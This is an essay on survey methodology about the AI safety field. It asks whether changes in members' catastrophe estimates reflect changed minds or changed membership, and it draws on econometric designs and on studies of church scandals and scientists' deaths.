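# Field-wide shocks as natural experiments on membership and belief in AI safety

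## Changed minds or changed membership

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some of its members study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to inspect and control them. Others work on law, company policy and public opinion. The field is small and has grown fast. By rough counts, AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Those counts leave out many people, such as university researchers who do safety work under another name.

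Much of the field's money and many of its recruits have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with limited resources. The overlap is still large. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, level with global health and poverty. But many people belong to only one of the two groups, and some want more distance between them. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023. A majority of the 19 who replied agreed that most EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand.

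People who survey the field usually ask about the probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), and about timelines. P(doom) is roughly the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing every task better than people. The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered both, with 59 respondents who were attending a summit on existential risk ("x-risk"). Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

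Suppose a second survey a year later finds a mean of 40%. The same people may have raised their estimates (updating), or different people may now belong to the group (composition change), which can move the average even if no one's belief has changed. The difference matters to an outsider deciding whether to worry about AI. If people who know the subject raised their estimates because of something they saw, the rise is some evidence about AI, but if the calmer members left for other work, it is mostly evidence about who works in AI safety.

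### Selection and persuasion

Critics of the field's forecasts have mostly pointed to selection effects. In the comments on the February survey, one person called the respondents "heavily selected for belief alignment" and guessed that their cluster of opinion represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that respondents were probably selected for their timelines too, since people who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People worried about present-day harms, the commenter added, often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organiser accepted that the event selects for concern about existential risk, but doubted that the memos on the reading list had swayed attendees as much as the first commenter implied.

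In a more detailed version of the selection argument, the case for AI catastrophe has several steps, and people who reject a step tend to stop listening. Suppose there are five steps and each persuades 70% of those who reach it. Then about 17% of the original audience accept the whole case, and they go on to do the research, make the grants and hire the next cohort. Whether or not the conclusion is true, their position feels very secure to them, because almost everyone who has heard the full argument agrees with it, and most people who reached any given step rejected the objections of those who dropped out there.

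Selection explains a high average level of concern much better than a rising one. A filter that works the same way every year keeps the field more worried than the public, but it doesn't change the field's average. Selection can change the average only if the filter changes, the pool of people passing through it changes, or members start leaving at different rates. Critics who show that the field selects for concern have not yet shown that selection explains any particular change in its views.

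Those who think arguments and evidence explain the field's beliefs reply that the sceptical experts outside it are also a filtered group, because a professional forecaster who concludes that the risk is high may well leave general forecasting for AI safety. They also argue that the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction on first hearing, and that people may need long exposure before they can weigh it properly. If so, concern should rise with knowledge for good reasons.

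Concern about AI correlates with knowledge of safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with certain ideas from the safety literature. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism stems from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

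Field also tested persuasion more directly in a small experiment. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading one randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about AI or technology in general or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that a good argument quickly converts experts. The result is much less informative about years of reading, or about watching a machine do something one had thought impossible, which is the kind of evidence the persuasion side has in mind.

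Data collected over time has the same ambiguity. Pedersen and Moss found that the priority EA respondents give to AI risk has risen steadily across the surveys, and that highly engaged respondents rate it higher than others do. The yearly averages are consistent with engagement persuading people, but also with people who care about AI becoming more engaged while others disengage.

In the comments on the February survey, two readers tried to explain one such gap. Half of the summit's respondents gave a median date for AGI between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, half of the answers about full automation fell between around 2045 and some time after 2120. One reader attributed the summit's narrower spread to a more practical question, which asked about 90% of jobs rather than all of them. The other thought the main reason was that the surveys covered different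 people, and that the roughly two years between them mattered less. Neither could settle it from the two sets of answers alone.

Even surveys of the AI safety field itself differ in whom they include. For the 2021 *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the organiser approached researchers at particular institutions, among them OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), along with people who had recently left OpenAI. The 2026 organisers surveyed people coming to a summit. Comparing the two results would therefore mix changes in belief with changes in the field's membership and differences in who was surveyed.

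### Evaporative cooling

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007), by a founder of MIRI, is the best-known account of how changes in membership alone could make a group more extreme. It starts from the puzzle that cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails or a leader is disgraced. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, which makes the group more fanatical by making its individual members more fanatical. People who have given away their property in expectation of flying saucers cannot bear to admit the mistake, so they find reasons to believe harder.

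Yudkowsky's alternative is an analogy from physics. Experimenters can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by setting the wall of the trap a little above the atoms' average energy. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes with more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the remaining atoms falls even though none of them had to slow down. In a cult after a failed prophecy, the doubters correspond to the fast atoms. They had restrained the fanatics, and because they leave first, the average fervour of the remaining members rises.

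*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes a second stage that people who use the phrase tend to leave out. Once the moderates have gone, the remaining members argue only among themselves, the middle of the discussion shifts, and the undecided hear one side. Some of the remaining members then become more extreme. The full hypothesis therefore starts with a change in membership and ends with changes in belief, so finding that the remaining members had changed their minds would not refute it.

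The evidence in the post is anecdotal. One member of a group in a study of a failed prophecy walked out as soon as the predicted flying saucer failed to land. According to Yudkowsky, the followers who stayed with the novelist Ayn Rand after the exposure of an affair were the true believers. A transhumanist mailing list moved left after a few abusive members drove away the libertarians. The post cites no measurements of beliefs before and after any of these events.

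It is also not clear that moderates are the ones who leave. freedomandutility (2022), in *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, applied the idea to EA a month after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. A commenter objected that the people most likely to leave included those who cared most about transparency and evidence and felt that leading organisations had failed to live up to these principles. If that is right, departures would have weakened the group's commitment to its own principles. The direction in which departures shift a group's average views depends on who leaves, so determining it requires data on the people who left.

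### The arithmetic of a moving average

The two explanations fit into one equation. Divide the people involved into stayers, who are members both before and after some date, leavers, who are members only before it, and entrants, who are members only after it. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the stayers' mean belief before and after, $L_1$ the leavers' mean before, and $E_2$ the entrants' mean after. Let $l$ be the leavers' share of the group before and $e$ the entrants' share of the group after. The average before is then $S_1 + l(L_1 - S_1)$, the average after is $S_2 + e(E_2 - S_2)$, and subtracting the first from the second gives

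$$\text{change in average} = (S_2 - S_1) + e\,(E_2 - S_2) - l\,(L_1 - S_1).$$

The first term is updating among the stayers, and the other two are changes in composition through entry and exit. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any group, whatever its members believe or why.

Economists use the same formula for firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived it to measure how much of a country's productivity growth comes from existing firms improving and how much from new firms replacing old ones. Their main point is that entrants should be compared with stayers at the later date and leavers with stayers at the earlier date, because each term then measures how different the change would have been without the entrants or without the leavers.

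Older methods measured everyone against a single benchmark, which misleads when the whole population is moving. Suppose new evidence raises everyone's estimate from 20% to 26%, inside and outside the field, and half of the later members are new. The newcomers hold the same view as those who stayed, so they contributed nothing to the rise. Measuring them against the old average of 20% would credit them with three of the six points. Melitz and Polanec found that errors of this kind accounted for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing data over five years.

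Suppose a field has 100 members who, on average, put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. In story A, nobody joins or leaves, and everyone moves to 26%. In story B, nobody changes their mind, but 30 members who average 6% leave, and the remaining 70 already averaged 26%.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 20% | 20% |
| Average after | 26% | 26% |
| Stayers' change | +6 points | 0 |
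| Entrants' term | 0 | 0 |
| Leavers' term | 0 | −0.3 × (6 − 26) = +6 points |

The average answers before and after a shock cannot by themselves show whether people changed their minds or left the field. The full distribution of answers may not show it either. Suppose that 30 people first answered 6% and 70 answered 26%. If the 30 then all moved to 26%, or all left, every remaining answer would be 26%. The field would have 100 members in the first case and 70 in the second, but a survey that reaches only part of a field of unknown size would not reveal the difference. Knowing who stayed and what they answered on both dates would settle the question.

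Real fields also have entrants, and in AI safety they may matter more than leavers. If the field did grow from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025, entrants made up at least 64% of it at the end, even if nobody left. The field's average could then have stayed flat while stayers became six points more worried, provided newcomers averaged nine or ten points below the stayers' new level. A flat average is therefore weak evidence that nobody changed their mind. Evaporative cooling is a theory about exits, so the large share of entrants is also a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

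The identity holds for means, but surveys of the field often lead with the median, which can behave quite differently. If one respondent at 95% dropped out of the February survey, its mean would fall by about a point and its median would barely move. The identity also doesn't show what caused a change. A programmer who becomes frightened by a new AI model and then takes a safety job has changed their mind because of evidence, but is counted in the entrants' term. A stayer who grows more extreme because the moderates have left is counted in the stayers' term, even though a change in membership caused the shift.

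### Why a dated shock looks useful

Over several years, people read, argue, burn out and change jobs, new graduates arrive, and AI itself keeps improving, all at the same time. A shock, as used here, is a sudden, datable event that reaches most of a field at once and that its members did not bring about by changing their beliefs. The periods before and after a shock can be close together, so comparing them mixes in less of the ordinary turnover. A shock must meet further conditions to count as a natural experiment, in which events expose some people or periods to a cause and leave comparable ones unexposed.

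With a shock, researchers can also examine why the field's views might have changed. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave people new information about AI and put hardly anyone in the field out of work, so we would expect it to affect people who stayed in the field first and bring in newcomers later. The collapse of FTX that same month took away funding for AI safety work but gave nobody new evidence about how dangerous AI is. If the field's estimates of the risk of catastrophe had jumped in the months after the collapse, the first explanation to check would be that people with lower estimates had left.

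## What a shock must satisfy to tell the two apart

Knowing the date of a shock is not enough to tell updating from composition change, because one shock can cause both. Suppose a large funder of AI safety work collapses. Over the next few months, some grantees take jobs elsewhere, and some students who had planned to enter the field choose another career. Some of those who remain lose confidence in the movement's leaders and, as a result, in those leaders' views about AI. The people who left, the students who never entered and the members who changed their minds all shift the field's average belief at about the same time.

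The speed of a change helps a little in telling the two apart. People can change their minds in an afternoon, but they usually need weeks to leave a job and longer to qualify for a new one. If the average jumps within days of a shock, the cause is therefore more likely to be people updating their beliefs than people joining or leaving the field. But a shock can change who answers a survey just as quickly.

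### The conditions

A shock is informative only if people did not anticipate it. Engineers who test a new model for months before its release have mostly updated their beliefs by launch day, so a survey the week before already contains part of the effect. Political scientists have studied this problem in opinion polls that were under way when a dramatic event occurred. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández point out that people who see an event coming can also put off answering until it has happened, and so choose whether they are counted in the before or after group.

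They also warn about events whose timing someone chose, such as a scandal that a partisan newspaper holds back until a bigger story will distract from it. Changes of strategy at AI safety organisations have a similar weakness. Leaders often change strategy because their own beliefs have changed, so the announcement is not a shock to them, though it may be a shock to staff who had no say in it.

No other event that could change the same beliefs should happen at the same time as the shock. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in political attitudes might reflect either the attack or the holiday. The problem is worse in AI safety, because a yearly survey cannot show whether the FTX collapse or the simultaneous launch of ChatGPT changed an average between 2022 and 2023. Reactions to the shock,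 such as press coverage and public statements, are less of a problem, but they make the cause less precise because the estimate then covers the shock and everything it set off.

The question, the way of finding respondents and people's willingness to answer must also stay the same, though the organisers don't control the last. After a coup, supporters of the fallen government may stop talking to pollsters, which would make opinion seem to have swung further than it did. Only 8 of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed checked whether the event changed who failed to respond.

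Finally, researchers need to link each person's answers from before and after the shock, or to compare groups that the shock affected to different degrees, and ideally both. Linking answers lets them separate people who stayed in the field from those who left or joined. Comparing groups gives them some idea of what would have happened without the shock.

### Four types of people

The terms "stayer", "leaver" and "entrant" describe what people did. To work out what the shock caused, we also need to know what they would have done without it. Statisticians who study missing data therefore sort people by membership in both situations, which gives four types. Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, divide each of them again by whether the person was present beforehand. Applied to a field hit by a shock, their eight groups look like this:

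| Type | Member afterwards without the shock? | Member afterwards with the shock? | If a member before | If not a member before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member whatever happens | Yes | Yes | Stayer | Entrant who was coming anyway |
| Driven out | Yes | No | Leaver | Recruit who never arrives |
| Brought in | No | Yes | Stayer who was about to quit | Entrant whom the shock attracted |
| Never a member afterwards | No | No | Leaver who was going anyway | Outsider |

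A survey can't identify a person's type, because each person experiences only one of the two situations, with the shock or without it. Most stayers would probably have stayed without the shock, but a few may have been about to resign when it made the work feel urgent. Some leavers had already accepted another job and would have left anyway. The distinction matters because each research design measures belief updating in only some of these types.

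### Asking the same people twice

The most direct design is a panel. Before the shock, researchers record each member's name and answer. Afterwards they ask the same people the same question, subtract each person's first answer from their second, and average the differences. People who join or leave cannot affect the result, because the design compares each respondent only with themselves.

A panel of members therefore measures updating among stayers: people who would have remained members with or without the shock, and the few whom it kept from quitting. If the organisers drop people who leave the field, the panel doesn't show how the views of those driven out changed. It also lacks earlier answers from entrants, unless it began with a wider population, such as all machine-learning researchers, some of whom later moved into safety work.

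Stayers may change their minds for reasons other than the shock. AI keeps improving, and they would have learned something between the two dates anyway. Muñoz and colleagues note that researchers often re-interview panel respondents long after the event, when its effect may have faded and other events have intervened. So a yearly panel can show that people changed their minds without showing why.

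### Surveys that a shock interrupts

If a survey is already running when the shock arrives, researchers can use the unexpected-event design, which compares people who answered just before the shock with people who answered just after. This design needs no second survey wave, and the two groups can answer within days of each other. It requires that the timing of people's answers be unrelated to their beliefs.

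That is often false. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of a French survey that ran from October 2014 to March 2015, during which terrorists attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people interviewed before it. But they were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. The researchers narrowed the comparison to 20 days on either side of the attack, reweighted the earlier respondents to resemble the later ones, and allowed for differences between regions. The estimate rose to 1.07, so the mismatch had hidden part of the effect.

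Interviewers often move from one area to the next, so people interviewed before a shock may live in different places from those interviewed after it. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, objects mainly on this ground to treating surprise as sufficient. In an online survey of a professional community, the keenest members may reply right away and the marginal ones only after several reminders. A shock in the second week would then seem to have made the field less committed. One check is to split the pre-shock responses at their midpoint and test for a difference between the two halves, since the shock could not have caused one. Muñoz and colleagues found a placebo test of this kind in only 6 of the 44 studies.

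The mailing list determines whose updating this design measures. Suppose the organisers fix the list before the shock, contact people in random order and accept answers from those who have since quit. If everyone replies, the comparison covers all the original members, including those the shock drives out. If the organisers accept only people who call themselves members on the day they answer, the later group lacks anyone who has already left and may include newcomers. Surveying within a week limits this problem, since few people will have left by then. But it also restricts the finding to quick reactions, and people may take months to decide what a new AI system implies about the risk of catastrophe.

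An interrupted time series uses many earlier measurements instead of one. Researchers fit a trend to the period before the shock, extend it past that date, and compare it with what happened. If a field's yearly averages were 14%, 16%, 18% and 20%, the trend predicts 22% for the next year, and an observed 26% is 4 points above it. A before-and-after comparison would count the full 6-point rise from 20% as the effect of the shock.

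But the time series averages over the whole field, so the 4 extra points may come from any mixture of updating, exit and entry. It therefore does not estimate updating for any of the four types. The same method would estimate updating for stayers if applied to a panel, and would show whether membership departed from its trend on the same date if applied to staff numbers. Four data points are also very few for fitting a trend, and daily averages from a single survey rest on so few respondents that they vary a lot by chance.

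### Comparing people with different exposure

Difference-in-differences replaces the extrapolated trend with a comparison group. Suppose grantees of a collapsed funder averaged 20% before the collapse and 27% after it, while grantees of other funders went from 20% to 22%. Subtracting the other grantees' 2-point rise from the 7-point rise gives an estimated effect of 5 points from losing the funder. This assumes that, without the collapse, the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount.

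A field-wide shock reaches most of the field, so the comparison group is usually less exposed rather than unexposed, and difference-in-differences cancels out whatever the shock did to both groups equally. If a new AI system raised everyone's fear by 10 points, the estimate would be zero. The design suits the loss of a grant, which affects some people much more than others, better than it suits news that everyone reads on the same day.

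Difference-in-differences can also mislead when each survey draws a new sample, because the makeup of the group may change between surveys. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) describes an earlier study of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. The first internet users were younger and richer than those who followed, so average spending on music among internet users could fall simply because the later users had never been willing to pay much for it. A naive comparison would then attribute too much of the decline to Napster.

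Suppose the exposed group in AI safety starts out half technical researchers, whose probability estimates average 10%, and half policy staff, whose estimates average 30%. After the shock, the group is a quarter technical and three quarters policy, and no one has changed their mind. The group's average still rises from 20% to 25%. If the comparison group's mix and beliefs stayed the same, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 5 percentage points when the true effect on beliefs is zero.

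Comparing technical researchers with technical researchers and policy staff with policy staff removes this error. Sant'Anna and Xu show that a subtler one can remain, because the usual methods average the effects over the mix of people in both surveys. Suppose the shock had actually raised the policy staff's estimates by 8 points and left the technical researchers' unchanged. If the surveys are the same size, policy staff make up 62.5% of the exposed respondents across both, so the usual methods give an average effect of 5 points. But policy staff make up 75% of the exposed respondents in the later survey, so the correct average for that group is 6 points.

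Sant'Anna and Xu propose a method that uses the later mix. It estimates the effect for exposed people who are members after the shock. This group includes people who would have been members anyway and people the shock brought in, but not people it drove out. They also provide a test that compares this estimate with one that assumes an unchanged mix. A large gap suggests that composition affects the result. If the mix was stable, their method is somewhat less precise than one that assumes stability, because it cannot pool information from both surveys about what kinds of people belong to each group.

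The correction works only for characteristics that the survey recorded. If the calmest policy staff left and the most worried stayed, their departure would still look like updating when policy staff are compared across the two surveys. Evaporative cooling predicts this kind of exit, so adjusting for job, age and seniority cannot rule it out. Newcomers of a kind the field never had before are also a problem, because the earlier survey includes nobody comparable.

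Rathnayake and colleagues prove that comparing changes among stayers in the exposed and unexposed groups of a panel also generally fails, even when exposure is random. Their example is an experiment at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency, which let 131 call-centre employees with even-numbered birthdays work from home and kept 118 with odd-numbered birthdays in the office. During the experiment, 34.8% of the office group left the company, compared with 16.0% of the home group. The remaining home workers therefore included people who would have quit if they had been kept in the office, while their counterparts in the office group had left, so the groups that a lottery had made comparable at the start differed by the end.

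### Bounds when exposure drives people out

We can count the extra people in the group with fewer departures, though we cannot identify them. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, used such a count to put limits on how much Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages. A lottery decided who could enrol, but wages exist only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had a job. A survey of current members has the same gap, because it records beliefs only for those who remain.

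Suppose 100 members of a field are exposed to a shock and 100 are not, and the two groups are alike at the start. Afterwards, 70 of the exposed and 90 of the unexposed remain. If exposure only pushes people out, so that anyone who would stay when exposed would also stay when unexposed, then the 70 exposed members who remain would have stayed either way. The 90 unexposed members who remain consist of 70 such people and 20 who would have left if exposed. A fair comparison of those who remain must exclude these 20, who make up 22% of the 90.

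Nobody knows which 20 they are, so Lee's method uses the two extreme possibilities. Suppose that 20 of the unexposed remainers now put the probability of catastrophe at 7%, 50 at 21% and 20 at 42%, which averages 22.6%. Dropping the 20 lowest answers leaves an average of 27%, and dropping the 20 highest leaves 17%. The true average for the 70 comparable people must lie between these. If the exposed remainers average 30%, exposure raised the average estimate among people who would stay either way by between 3 and 13 points, and composition change cannot account for the whole difference. If they average 25%, the effect is between −2 and +8 points, so composition change could account for all of it.

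In general, if a share $r_0$ of the unexposed and a smaller share $r_1$ of the exposed remain, the proportion to trim from the unexposed remainers is

$$\frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_0}, \qquad \text{here } \frac{0.9 - 0.7}{0.9} \approx 22\%.$$

The bounds are narrower when the two groups stay at closer rates, because less has to be trimmed. Four years after the Job Corps lottery, about 61% of those offered a place had jobs, compared with 57% of the others. Because more of the programme group had jobs, Lee trimmed 6.8% of its workers and found a wage effect between roughly −2% and +9%. Filling in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value instead gave a range from −75% to +80%.

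With a panel, researchers can trim people's changes instead of their levels, as Rathnayake and colleagues do. This should narrow the bounds considerably for beliefs about AI, because members' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ widely, but few members are likely to change their answers by that much between surveys. At Ctrip, the estimated benefit of working from home was 0.18 standard deviations of performance when comparing only employees who stayed. For employees who would have stayed whether or not they worked from home, the bounds ran from 0.006 to 0.38.

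The bounds are valid only if exposure pushes everyone in the same direction, an assumption Lee calls fundamentally untestable with data on exposure, membership and outcomes alone. It is plausible for a lost grant, since few people stay in a field because their funding has vanished. It is much less plausible when an organisation turns from research to public campaigning, which may drive out researchers while keeping campaigners who would otherwise have quit. Suppose the change drives out 10 researchers and keeps 10 such campaigners, so that 80% remain in both the exposed and the unexposed group. The formula then trims nobody and the bounds shrink to a single number, which looks precise but may be wrong. As a partial check, Lee suggests testing whether the remaining members of the two groups still have similar backgrounds.

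The assumption seems to have failed even in Lee's own application. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, found that Job Corps raised employment for some kinds of people and lowered it for others. Semenova therefore lets the direction of the effect depend on characteristics recorded beforehand. In AI safety, that could mean assuming that a turn to campaigning can push researchers out but never keep them in, with the reverse for campaigners, and trimming each profession separately.

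Researchers can also drop the assumption if enough people stay. In the example, 10 unexposed and 30 exposed people left. Even if nobody would have left in both cases, at least 60 of every 100 would stay either way. To be cautious, researchers would therefore trim 30 of the 90 unexposed remainers and 10 of the 70 exposed ones. Suppose the exposed remainers' average of 30% came from 10 people at 12%, 50 at 30% and 10 at 48%. The bounds then widen from between +3 and +13 to between −1 and about +17, and the data no longer rule out that nobody changed their mind. The evidence for updating in this example therefore comes from both the survey and the assumption about who leaves.

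Exposure often varies in degree, with one person losing a tenth of their income and another all of it. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method to this case. The bounds then apply only to people who would stay in the field at every level of exposure studied, so including the worst-hit grantees shrinks the group the bounds describe.

### People who leave because they changed their minds

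Lee's bounds estimate updating only for people who would be members with or without the shock. But a person who stops believing that AI is dangerous has a good reason to stop working on AI safety, and surveys of the field miss people who leave for this reason.

Suppose all 100 members start at 20%. A shock persuades 20 of them that the danger is much smaller, so they drop to 5% and quit, while the other 80 stay at 20%. The group's average is 20% both before and after the shock, and a panel of stayers also shows no change. Every term in the accounting identity is zero, because the leavers held the same view as everyone else in the first survey. Yet the average among the original 100 has fallen to 17%.

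The bounds have the same limitation. Given a comparison group of 100 unexposed people who all stay at 20%, the method trims a fifth of them. The average is still 20% whichever fifth it removes, so the estimated effect is exactly zero. That estimate is correct for the people who would stay with or without the shock, but an outsider would be badly wrong to conclude from it that the shock had convinced nobody.

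The dates of the surveys can also change how the episode appears. If one survey ran after the 20 had changed their minds but before they resigned, the series would read 20%, 17%, 20%. The rise at the end would look like evaporative cooling, and in a sense it would be, but the moderates who left were ordinary members until the shock changed their views. Without the middle survey, the field would appear to have lost a fifth of its staff for reasons unrelated to belief.

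If nobody surveys the leavers, their later answers could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. The average among the original members could then have changed by between −4 and +16 points, a range so wide that it is almost useless. If a survey reached half of the leavers and all 10 answered 5%, the range would narrow to between −3.5 and +6.5 points. Surveying all of them would give the true change, −3 points.

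Lee points out that more intensive data collection can reach people a survey missed, but it can't supply a wage for someone who has no job. People who leave AI safety still have beliefs about AI, so researchers can follow up with them to get the missing answers.

Researchers should follow up soon after people leave. Someone who loses a grant, moves to other work and decides two years later that the danger was exaggerated has also gone from 20% to 5%, but they left first, and leaving may have changed their mind. An answer within weeks of leaving would distinguish this person from the 20 in the example. To get one, researchers must keep leavers on the mailing list and ask them the same question as everyone else.

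## Church scandals, deaths of leading scientists and a failed prophecy

American Catholics are one group in which researchers can still question people who have left. In the General Social Survey (GSS), researchers interview a new national sample every two years or so, and ask people for both their current religion and the one they grew up in. A study of people raised Catholic can therefore include those who have since left the Church, along with their answers to the questions about God. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) uses these answers to study how the scandals over sexual abuse by Catholic clergy affected churchgoing and faith.

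### Three thousand scandals with different dates

They assembled a list of 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010, each with an address and the date of the first newspaper article about the accusation. If a priest working in one town was accused of abuse during his time in another, they counted a scandal in both towns. The news often came decades after the alleged abuse, so its timing probably depended little on what local Catholics believed when it broke. Many of the accusations followed a *Boston Globe* exposé of a single priest in January 2002.

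Because scandals broke in different places in different years, Bottan and Perez-Truglia could compare each place with itself before its scandal, and with places that had no scandal at that time. For an outcome $y$ in postal district $z$ and year $t$, they estimated

$$y_{z,t} = \alpha_{pre}\,S^{pre}_{z,t} + \alpha_{short}\,S^{short}_{z,t} + \alpha_{long}\,S^{long}_{z,t} + X_{z,t}\beta + \varepsilon_{z,t}.$$

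The three $S$ terms count the district's scandals that will break within the next two years, those that broke in the past three years or so, and those that broke at least four years ago. $X$ includes a separate level for each district and each year, which removes national trends and lasting differences between districts. The first coefficient, $\alpha_{pre}$, is a placebo test and should be zero, since the scandals it covers have not broken yet.

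It was close to zero for the main measures of religious participation. Four or more years after a scandal, religious organisations in the district employed about 3% fewer people. Catholics made up about 30% of the population in the affected counties, so if only they reacted, participation among them fell by about 9%. The effect in neighbouring districts was less than half as large, and the number of non-Catholic religious schools did not change.

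Comparing more and less exposed groups misses any effect the news from Boston had on Catholics everywhere. Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of participation, since a church that is paying for lawsuits may lay people off even if attendance hasn't fallen. That is one reason to look at the survey answers.

### Leaving the Church while believing in God

The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of one scandal per 25,000 county residents on people raised Catholic, with standard errors in brackets.

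| | Up to 3 years after | 4 or more years after |
|---|---|---|
| Is Catholic | −14.2 (5.3) | −10.4 (5.1) |
| Has another religion | +9.9 (5.5) | +1.1 (3.4) |
| Attends services more than once a month | +7.4 (6.1) | −12.2 (4.7) |
| Believes in God | +5.7 (7.2) | +0.6 (6.7) |
| Believes in an afterlife | −1.5 (7.1) | +1.2 (4.6) |

In the long run, many people stopped calling themselves Catholic or going to church, but there is no sign that they stopped believing. Bottan and Perez-Truglia conclude that belief did not fall as far as attendance. The evidence for this is fairly clear for belief in an afterlife, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 10. It is weaker for belief in God, where the interval just includes a fall of 12 points. The data cannot rule out a small loss of faith in either case.

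Suppose the researchers had surveyed only people who still went to church. Say that 60 of 100 people raised Catholic attend, and 54 of those 60 believe in an afterlife. After a scandal, 12 of them stop attending, including 8 believers. Belief among churchgoers then rises from 90% to 96% through evaporative cooling, although nobody has changed their mind. The rise looks as if the scandal made churchgoers more devout, but a survey of all 100 people would find the same number of believers as before.

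The GSS is not a panel, however, so it cannot show that individuals kept their beliefs. Some people may have lost their faith while others gained it. People may also have moved to another county after a scandal, in which case their answers would be counted there.

A bigger problem with applying the result to AI safety is that religious beliefs usually date from childhood. Bottan and Perez-Truglia suggest that changes in participation early in life might matter more. People in AI safety mostly formed their views about AI as adults, often through the same organisations and friends they would lose by leaving. Their beliefs may therefore depend much more on membership than a Catholic's belief in God does.

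In the long run, a scandal also reduced the charitable giving itemised on tax returns in the district by about 1.3%, and giving to Catholic charities that provide social services by about 13%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how far people raised Catholic trusted others or thought it important to help them. They favour the explanation that people who leave no longer have a congregation asking them for money, telling them about good causes and putting some pressure on them to give. If that is right, a drop in donations or attendance after a scandal is poor evidence that people have stopped believing in the cause.

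### Where the leavers went

*Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman 2011, a working paper published in a journal in 2013) used a coarser measure of the same shock, the number of new allegations in each state and year. Hungerman compared these counts with nearly 22,000 GSS responses and estimated that the scandal caused the Church to lose about 2 million members, or 3% of American Catholics. Other religions gained from this loss at first, but over the following years more people reported having no religion.

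The table above shows the same sequence. Former Catholics may have tried another church and then given up on churches altogether. But neither study followed individuals, so those who left for another church may simply have gone quickly, while those who ended up with no religion took longer to decide.

Surprisingly few former Catholics had become Episcopalians, the Protestants most like Catholics in worship and doctrine. Of the 3,251 former Catholics in a large 2007 survey, only 2% had joined them, while about four times as many had become Baptists. The Southern Baptists' own records are consistent with this, showing that their membership in a state rose by about half a percent for every 10 new allegations against Catholic clergy there. Catholic records would have been much less useful because the Church typically keeps counting people who have left. Researchers who cannot get a list of leavers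 from a group may find those people in the records of the groups they joined.

A Catholic who becomes a Baptist has presumably changed their mind about some things, such as the authority of priests, while still believing in God. The finding that people kept their beliefs therefore applies to beliefs the scandal had no bearing on. A survey after a scandal in AI safety would need separate questions about the danger of AI and about trust in the field's leaders, because the scandal would give people an obvious reason to revise only the second.

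We also cannot attribute every departure after a scandal to the scandal. In a 2009 follow-up with 699 former Catholics, which Hungerman also used, about a quarter named the abuse scandal as an important reason for leaving. The most common reason was gradually drifting away.

### The death of a leading scientist

A scandal affects everyone in a church, whereas a death removes one person and may change who else takes part. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still doing research when they died, at a median age of 61.

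The researchers first defined each scientist's field. They took every paper on which the scientist was the senior author in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to collect the papers most similar to it in keywords, title and abstract. They treated each of the 3,076 collections as a subfield. The algorithm ignored citations and collaborations, so it did not select papers for being written by friends of the dead scientist.

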